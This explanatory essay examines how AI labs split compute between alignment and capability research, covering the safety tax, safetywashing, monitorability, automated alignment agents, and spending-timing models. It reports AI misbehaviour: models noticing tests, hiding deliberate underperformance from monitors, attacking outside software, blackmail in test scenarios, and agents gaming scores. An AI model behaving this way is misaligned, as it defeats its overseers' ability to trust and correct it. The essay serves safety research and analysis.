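The figure of less than 2 percent dates from 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment work at every stage of training, from choosing pretraining data to grading answers in reinforcement learning, so outsiders can no longer measure alignment's share of compute by comparing one late stage with the rest.

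Models now also reason at length before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Huang and colleagues that safety training can damage this reasoning. Conversely, Li and colleagues found, also in 2025, that training a model on written-out reasoning made it much less safe.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have eliminated the tax in models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each training step moves a model's parameters in some direction. Let s be the direction that most improves safety and r the direction that most improves reasoning. When s points partly against r, so that s · r is negative, their method removes the opposing part:

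corrected s = s − (s · r / |r|²) r

Suppose r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2). The safety step would set reasoning back by one unit. The corrected step is (0, 2), which leaves reasoning unchanged.

But the part of the safety step discarded to protect reasoning would have improved safety. When the two directions conflict strongly, little of the step remains, so Sun and colleagues pick the reasoning examples that conflict least. They report that their models still became safer than those trained by other methods. The protection for reasoning is approximate and depends on taking small steps, so the mathematics doesn't fully support the claim to have eliminated the tax on reasoning.

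They also count the tax as zero when safety training improves reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead subtracts the score after safety training from the score before, so the tax is negative when the score improves. By that measure, InstructGPT had a positive tax on translation and a large negative tax on customers' requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing synthetic text meant to improve alignment into the pretraining data had only a marginal effect on general capability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together because the evidence doesn't show that a loss is unavoidable.

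### Capability research under another name

If alignment work can improve products, a lab can also present ordinary product work as alignment. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability.

Researchers took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They reduced each model's scores to a single number, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then compared the ranking by this number with the ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the researchers called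 anything below 40 percent low.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
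| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked capability, and most of those tracked training compute about as closely. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety progress, which the paper calls safetywashing.

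This can happen by accident when researchers measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence, while another is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second because it also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

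These results concern benchmarks and don't show that safety teams use their compute to improve capabilities. A safety property can be real and still improve as models grow. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers leave such properties to the rest of the industry and work on problems that persist or get worse. The negative rows of the table are good candidates. The study left out some areas without established benchmarks, including research into models' internal workings.

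Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark they used, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and says which are unsafe. Models that did better on a general knowledge test tended to have higher headline scores (a correlation of 0.76), but they were hardly better at recognising harmless records (a correlation of 0.16). A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

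In fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leak information, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −44 percent. This suggests that making models more capable doesn't by itself solve at least some safety problems. However, the samples are small. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −64 percent across seven models, disappeared when Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 18 models.

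### Judging research by the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who later co-wrote "Safetywashing", had already proposed a remedy in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They want researchers to measure how a method affects general capability as well as safety, and to show that it improves the balance between the two. They call an unintended gain in capability a capabilities externality.

Suppose one method cuts a model's harmful answers from 10 percent to 5 percent and leaves its capability unchanged, while another cuts them to 4 percent and also raises the model's scores on reasoning tests. A product manager would choose the second, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the first, because a more capable model can do more harm as well as more good, and many other people already work on capability. They cite training on users' preferences, the approach behind InstructGPT, as an example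 of a safety goal that predictably affects capability, since users prefer smarter models.

They acknowledge that capability work can also help safety. For instance, pretraining makes models more robust, and an agent that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents. Some researchers go further and argue that they need to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. The two reply that many important problems can be studied without doing so, and that safety researchers can wait for others to develop the capabilities they need.

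The test is sensible for choosing projects but hard to apply fully. A team can measure how a method changes its own model, but not what competitors will build with the idea after publication. The largest effects of RLHF, for example, came later, through ChatGPT and its rivals. The test also works against a lab's commercial interest, because managers have most reason to fund safety work that improves the product. Research that passes the test most clearly will therefore often depend on other funding or on managers who care about more than sales.

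### Paying for reasoning that people can check

Some safety measures do take compute from the product. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) quantifies the extra compute needed to keep a model's written reasoning informative enough to reveal misbehaviour.

OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. To compare large and small models at equal capability, it varied how long each one reasoned. It then used another model to predict from the reasoning whether, for example, the model that produced it had cheated.

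A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large one that reasoned briefly. It was also easier to monitor, possibly because a larger model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. But the small model needed more inference compute, and the large model would have given slightly better answers if OpenAI had used that extra compute to let it reason longer. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax" and says labs may have to accept it as models take on riskier work.

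The result is preliminary because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability on tasks similar to those in training. OpenAI also did not account for the extra time users might have to wait.

Unlike the compute used to train InstructGPT, this compute is needed again for every answer. The invented lab in the first section used 40,000 chips to serve customers and 1,000 for alignment research. If easier monitoring required 10 percent more inference compute, the lab would need another 4,000 chips, four times as many as it uses for alignment research. Running the monitors would add further overhead, which OpenAI has put at about 20 percent.

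### Astra's better behaviour and less readable reasoning

GPT-6 Astra shows effects in both directions. The fall in misaligned outcomes from 18.8 to 3.4 percent comes from a test in which agents used email, web browsers and sales software. OpenAI gave them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes easy, although every task could be done safely. The 3.4 percent figure is for Astra without the confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to ask the user for approval and is on by default for users.

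| Misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

For users, then, the rate fell from 8.0 to 3.0 percent. The policy alone had cut Sol's rate by more than half, but it interrupted people for approval. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so further safety training could eventually let agents interrupt less often. OpenAI also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol and handles harmful ones more safely, so at least on OpenAI's own tests, the better behaviour did not make the model less useful to customers.

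Other tests also suggest an improvement but are harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra voiced suspicion of being tested more often, but the gap was just as large when OpenAI excluded runs in which either model had done so. However, the monitor judged these runs by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the improvement may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The workplace test should suffer less from this problem because it counted outcomes such as payments and leaks.

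Outside testers were cautious too. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, found that Astra's output showed awareness of being tested in half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs of a hard hacking exercise. The number of runs with such attacks fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

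OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating details. It could also solve many more problems without writing any reasoning. When OpenAI told it to perform badly on purpose and hide it, monitors built to catch this sometimes failed to.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the shift and doesn't blame alignment training. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it doubts that changes in the model's design are the explanation. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with its ability to do without written reasoning. This looks like a case of capability work harming safety. Less than nine months earlier, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did little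 harm to monitorability, but warned that much larger training runs might harm it.

### Products as a source of money and access

Labs that sell products can argue that product revenue funds safety research, and that only a company with its own frontier models can study such models properly. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its scaling policy, warning that a lab that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

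The claim about money is only partly right. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's 2025 revenue exceeded its inference costs by $1.8 billion, before salaries and other expenses. Its research compute cost $4.1 billion, so customers could have covered at most 44 percent of that, and investors had to cover the rest. But if 6 percent of research compute went to safety, as in the week Anthropic measured in July 2026, safety work would have cost about $250 million, or about a seventh of the $1.8 billion surplus.

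The same revenue also pays for the work that makes safety research necessary. At a 6 percent share, a lab spends almost $16 on other research for each dollar of safety compute. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the argument that a well-meaning team must race ahead to make AI safe. They doubted that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and thought that putting more resources into safety research might reduce risk more than racing would.

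The claim about access to models and data is stronger. OpenAI's monitorability study required a family of specially trained models and their full reasoning, and companies often keep such reasoning from outsiders. Much of InstructGPT's training data came from customers' prompts, and OpenAI built some of Astra's safety tests from difficult conversations with real users. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had a near-final Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on only two of them. It couldn't compare that reasoning with Sol's because it had no access to Sol's.

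But researchers don't always need to own a frontier model. Sun and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University, worked on models with up to 671 billion parameters. Labs could also give outside testers much more time and access than Apollo had.

Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, sells no product, so it has no customers competing for its chips and no launch dates to meet. It also has no sales revenue, so investors would have to provide about $250 million a year for it to match even Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute in 2025. Without users, it can't learn from how a deployed model fails.

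The company has given up products, but it intends to build a superintelligence itself, so it must still divide its chips between making the system powerful and making it safe. It hasn't published how it divides them. Its investors presumably expect a return, so pressure to finish quickly could come from them instead of from customers.

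## What more compute buys in alignment research

Freeing chips for alignment research, as Safe Superintelligence could, helps only if researchers are short of them. They might instead lack colleagues or a good idea of what to try. OpenAI's Superalignment team evidently wanted more compute, since it kept making requests that executives refused, but doubling the supply would make little difference to some alignment researchers.

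### Which research needs many chips

Compute matters most when researchers have to train the models they study. In OpenAI's study of readable reasoning, for example, repeating the largest training run twice to check that the result wasn't due to chance would have taken as much pretraining compute as 200 of the smallest runs.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, needs many chips because researchers have to run the model while they record what happens inside it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 H100s to hold it in memory. A good laptop can hold a model with two billion parameters, but nobody can be sure that the larger model works the same way.

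Testing a fix for a rare failure takes many runs. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 long tasks, and a team thinks it has a fix that halves the rate. To distinguish the improvement from luck, the team needs roughly 24,000 runs without the fix, where it expects 24 failures, and 24,000 with it, where it expects 12. If each run occupies a chip for an hour, the test costs about $72,000 to $144,000 at the rental prices used earlier.

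Theory needs almost no compute. A mathematician can work out on paper whether a person judging a debate between two AI systems would notice when one of them is wrong. A few hundred dollars of chip time can pay for dozens of experiments on small models.

### A simple production function

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. A common one, applied to alignment research, is

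output = A × C^0.3 × L^0.7

where C is compute, L is research labour and A covers everything else, including the quality of the ideas. If compute doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23 percent. Doubling output through compute alone would take about ten times as many chips. Doubling the labour instead would raise output by 62 percent.

This is an illustration, because nobody has measured these exponents for alignment research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour an exponent of 0.7 because labour makes up around 70 percent of research and development spending in general. AI research probably relies more on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute's exponent were the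 remaining two thirds, doubling compute would raise output by 59 percent. But Anthropic says that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, so a lower compute exponent may suit that research better.

Even with the lower exponent, a small activity can gain a lot from a modest transfer. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research compute from 6 to 12 percent without moving any staff, safety output would rise by 23 percent. Capability research's share would fall from 94 to 88 percent, which with the same exponents would reduce its output by about 2 percent, though the company might still value that 2 percent more than the safety gain.

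All this assumes that chips can partly stand in for people. If each researcher can keep exactly 50 chips busy, a team of 20 gains nothing from its 1,001st chip. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. A more general function allows for any value of it:

output = (0.3 × C^r + 0.7 × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the first function. The table starts from an output of 1, with compute and labour in balance, and adds only compute.

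| How easily compute replaces labour | Output with twice the compute | Output with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| As in the first function (σ = 1) | 1.23 | 3.98 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 1.26 | 13.69 |

The answer hardly depends on σ for a single doubling of compute, unless compute can't replace labour at all, but it depends almost entirely on σ for a hundredfold increase. OpenAI would reach a hundredfold increase in three or four years at its recent growth rate.

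*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ for AI research as a whole. It examines whether OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used more compute per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which means compute replaces people easily. A second estimate assumes that the relevant measure of compute is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best model. Those experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, and this estimate of σ was about zero.

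The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues, a team that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and want labs to publish their spending on staff, experiments and inference for research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate exists, and compares the case with manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7. At that value, even unlimited compute would raise output to only 2.3 times its starting level.

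Whether compute and careful thought can replace each other may depend on the kind of alignment research. A team that works on small open models can probably replace some careful thought with more trials, but a team that has to test the newest model needs experiments at that model's scale, however clever its staff are.

Compute might also supply the labour. If an AI agent can do a researcher's work, doubling the chips can double both compute and labour, and so double output. Someone still has to divide up the work and combine the results. Epoch AI argues that the ability to do this could become the scarcer input if automation makes research labour abundant.

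### Agents with a score to improve

The best evidence that more compute can produce alignment results comes from two Anthropic experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem that Superalignment had studied in 2023, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it could.

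Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents had not worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system. The benefit of adding agents was also limited, because they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress unless Anthropic gave each one a different starting point.

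Anthropic suggested that running a large number of experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work. In August it followed up with a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of failure in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, privacy violations, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

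Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, choose a method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. Another model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a somewhat better chip than the H100, and a separate program scored the result.

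For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which is lower when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

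The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

About 150 attempts at half an hour each come to 75 chip-hours of compute, or $110 to $230 at H100 prices. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960. One failure therefore cost less than $1,200, not counting testing. Anthropic spent an estimated $350 million a quarter on compute for safety research, which suggests that chips don't limit research of this kind.

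Anthropic says the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but the evidence for this is weak. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten fixes, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The rule for rejecting harmful methods allowed these drops because the test had only 200 questions, too few to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The fixes probably carried an alignment tax that the experiment was too small to measure reliably.

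### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents made around 150 attempts per failure and learned from each one. Picking the best of so many attempts also inflates the winning score. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement was typically off by 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both scored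 above zero and passed the capability check.

Anthropic's own summary makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. It says that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is the average of six people's ideas. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed around 60 to 70 percent.

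Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in each of 30 new runs and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, so a shortage of ideas doesn't explain these failures.

But most of the ideas came from people. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agents used their compute mainly to refine what human researchers had discovered. They would have less to work with on problems where nobody has made progress.

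A further test came closer to what a lab needs. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model, using only about 2,400 training examples. This is more encouraging than April's failure on Sonnet 4. But the score covers only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score.

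### Open-ended questions

Most research has no score that an agent can try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

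The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Both authors rejected the work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

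Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time or money would have produced longer papers with the same flaws. In a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes. More compute did improve the writing and literature reviews, which had been much worse in earlier trials without extended reasoning.

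Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The team, which includes Narayanan, discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well in the August study, so the difference in results probably comes from the kind of task. The agents used compute well when an automatic score showed whether they were improving, but poorly when they had to judge that for themselves. Stronger models have come out since and may judge better.

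### Work that is hard to check

Some alignment questions resemble the August tasks, but many of the most important don't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can't test a very capable model by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge what the results imply about how the capable model would behave. People are unreliable at such judgements, and an agent that learns from their approval will learn to be convincing whether or not it is right. It may also make mistakes that no human would make and no reviewer would think to look for.

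Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are especially worried about combining evidence. Suppose a lab runs ten tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 30 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that a shared flaw makes every test useless, the chance of missing the model is about 10 percent, and a thousand more tests of the same kind wouldn't lower it. Agents built on the same model are likely to share flaws, so extra compute can make a lab more confident without making it safer.

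In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to run those experiments if a mistake leads a lab to release a dangerous model.

Anthropic has already had a milder version of this problem. Its audits before release did not reveal the misalignment behind its agents' break-ins, and it has since added tests for that behaviour. The August study also relied on automated audits and benchmarks, so its high scores can't rule out failures that those tests don't cover.

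Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

People have to check the methods, and adding chips doesn't give them more time. If an expert needs two hours to check one method properly, checking the 150 attempts at a single failure would take 300 hours. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its researchers, that would cost $45,000, while producing the attempts cost less than $1,200. A lab can save most of this money by checking only the leading methods, but then it depends on the automatic scores to choose them. Anthropic said in April that the main bottleneck could move from producing ideas to evaluating them.

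### Barak's case for scaling, and the case for missing concepts

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who teaches a course on AI safety, thinks alignment can advance through steady experimental work. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he says he doesn't believe that "all alignment is missing is one clever idea". Models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, he says, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. He thinks researchers need methods that turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what users intend, and need to improve them through many rounds of experiments.

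Barak also rejects waiting for an automated researcher, for which OpenAI has set a target date. He argues that AI can help with the experiments, but that labs will keep putting models into riskier uses in the meantime. He is encouraged that today's models show little sign of scheming or colluding with one another, because this lets labs use models to monitor other models when there are too few people to do it. If models began to scheme or collude, he says, it would be hard even to measure how well aligned they were.

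His argument supports giving alignment more compute, but only for methods that can use it. The August study provides one such method, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on harder failures, which may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each trial would then take much longer than half an hour, and alignment could fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

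Others argue that the field lacks the concepts it needs, and that no amount of compute will supply them. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. Doubling those physicists' budget would mostly have funded more research on something that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for stopping AI development on a stronger version of this view.

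The history of the aether gives some support to both sides. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 produced strong evidence against the aether, so paying for experiments was worthwhile. But physicists had no replacement until Einstein published special relativity 18 years later, and he didn't need a laboratory to develop it.

Solving at least one problem in alignment would take researchers' time and perhaps salaries, but very little compute. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing proposals for supervising systems smarter than people have no good way to combine evidence from tests that may share a flaw. Without one, a lab can run a thousand tests and still not know how much to trust the results.

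## How beliefs about timelines change the allocation

Finding a missing concept takes time, and researchers have only until dangerous systems arrive. Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as doing AI research without people. Two people who agree about the danger and the value of research can still disagree about how many chips safety research should get this year, because one expects AI to reach that level in 2027 and the other in 2050.

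### Research now or research later

Suppose a lab can do a piece of safety research this year or put it off for a few years. Later the same work would be k times as productive, because the tools will be better and the available models will resemble the dangerous ones more closely. But there is a probability p that the critical system, the first one able to cause a catastrophe, arrives before then and makes the late research useless. If research now is worth 1, later research is worth (1 − p)k on average, so waiting wins only if

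(1 − p)k > 1

If later research is twice as productive (k = 2) and p is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.8, less than the 1 that research now is worth. If p is 0.3, waiting is worth 1.4 and is the better choice. The two options are equal when p is 1 − 1/k, which is 50 percent if later research is twice as productive and 90 percent if it is ten times as productive.

This rule puts the whole budget in one period because it ignores diminishing returns. If doubling the spending in a period raises its output by only 23 percent, the lab should spend some of the budget in each period. The share to spend now is about 58 percent when p is 0.6 and 38 percent when p is 0.3. This change in timelines reverses the rule's answer but moves only a fifth of the budget.

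The example also leaves out work that researchers must do in sequence. If a method needs three year-long rounds of experiments, each building on the last, a lab that starts with two years left can't finish, however many chips it has. Training people also favors starting early, since a researcher who learns the field this year can work in every later year.

AI could make later research much cheaper, which favours waiting. Agents in Anthropic's August study reduced a known alignment failure for under $1,200. If AI made all alignment research 20 times as productive, waiting would be the better choice unless p was above 95 percent. But models that can do the hardest alignment research may arrive only shortly before the critical system, or may themselves be the critical system, which would leave the lab very little time to use them.

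A lab also can't save chip-hours the way a foundation saves money. If safety research doesn't use this month's chip-hours, they go to customers or capability research, and capability research brings the critical system closer. A lab that postpones safety work then has to give up chips later, when they may be worth even more to the business. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team before the team could receive any late allocation.

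### Ord's case for delay

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued for postponing most direct research. He compared people who plan for distant threats to a nearsighted person. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

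He made exceptions for work that is more valuable the earlier it happens, such as finding out that the field is heading in the wrong direction, learning skills, and recruiting. He wrote that an hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also included research that must go through many stages, but he was least certain about this factor because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and doing only as much direct research as those needed, such as early research that might show whether a risk was credible.

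Ord assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. In the survey he relied on, the median of 174 experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers among them by 2050. The decade he set aside ended in 2024. By his reasoning, direct research is now worth much more than it was, because researchers can study agents that have broken out of their sandboxes and because less time remains by most forecasts.

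In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to set a precise date and that the overall mix of work should reflect this uncertainty. For a lab, that would mean funding some projects that produce results within a year and others that need ten.

### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, worked out a schedule for a single charitable funder. Each year the funder spends some of its money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Spending x on research adds x^0.3 to a stock of knowledge, about 3 percent of which goes out of date each year. Research and influence combine into a level of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives at that level,

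probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l determines how steeply the odds improve around it. The curve is S-shaped, so a bit more preparation helps a funder a lot near S₀ but little far below or above it. The model averages the probability of success over all possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely each is, with a discount for other disasters. A program then searches for the schedule with the highest average.

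| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The table shows the average share of its savings that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Funders were spending at most 3 percent. In the medium case, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 39 percent compared with spending a steady 4 percent a year if the median arrival is 2030, and by 15 percent if it is 2040. These are relative gains, so with a 2030 median, a 20 percent chance would rise to about 28 percent.

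A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, because the funder has to reach the steep part of the curve quickly. If AGI is likely only by 2050, it calls for slower spending, because the funder can let its money grow first. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the money available for AI safety was growing by 20 percent a year and that this rate would fall to 8.5 percent within a decade.

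They also considered a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is close, after which the funder can spend quickly. Being able to spend a tenth of its money over the six months after the alarm raised the value of the plan by 36 percent. Under the best schedule, the funder also spent more before the alarm than it would have without one. Their alarm gives the exact date AGI will arrive, though, and no real warning is likely to be that precise.

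The percentages in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* depend on about 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, and sometimes no more. His estimate of the available money included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the essay came out. In one set of results, the heaviest spending began only after the most likely arrival date of AGI. A commenter on the forum version found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model.

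Their conclusion that funders were spending too slowly is more reliable than any single percentage, since it held across most of the inputs they tried. But it doesn't translate directly to a lab, because 35 percent of a foundation's savings isn't equivalent to 35 percent of a lab's compute. The model also assumes that the funder's choices don't affect when AGI arrives, which is reasonable for a charity but wrong for a company that can use the same chips for capability research.

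### Current forecasts and the case for waiting

Some current forecasts are earlier than any column in Cook and Corlouer's table. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company said in September that it had already built a "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The March 2028 date is also a target rather than a forecast, and a company may set an ambitious target to attract staff and investors.

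The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts sharply. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for when AI coding would become so capable that a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, a milestone it calls an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The AI Futures Project said these forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

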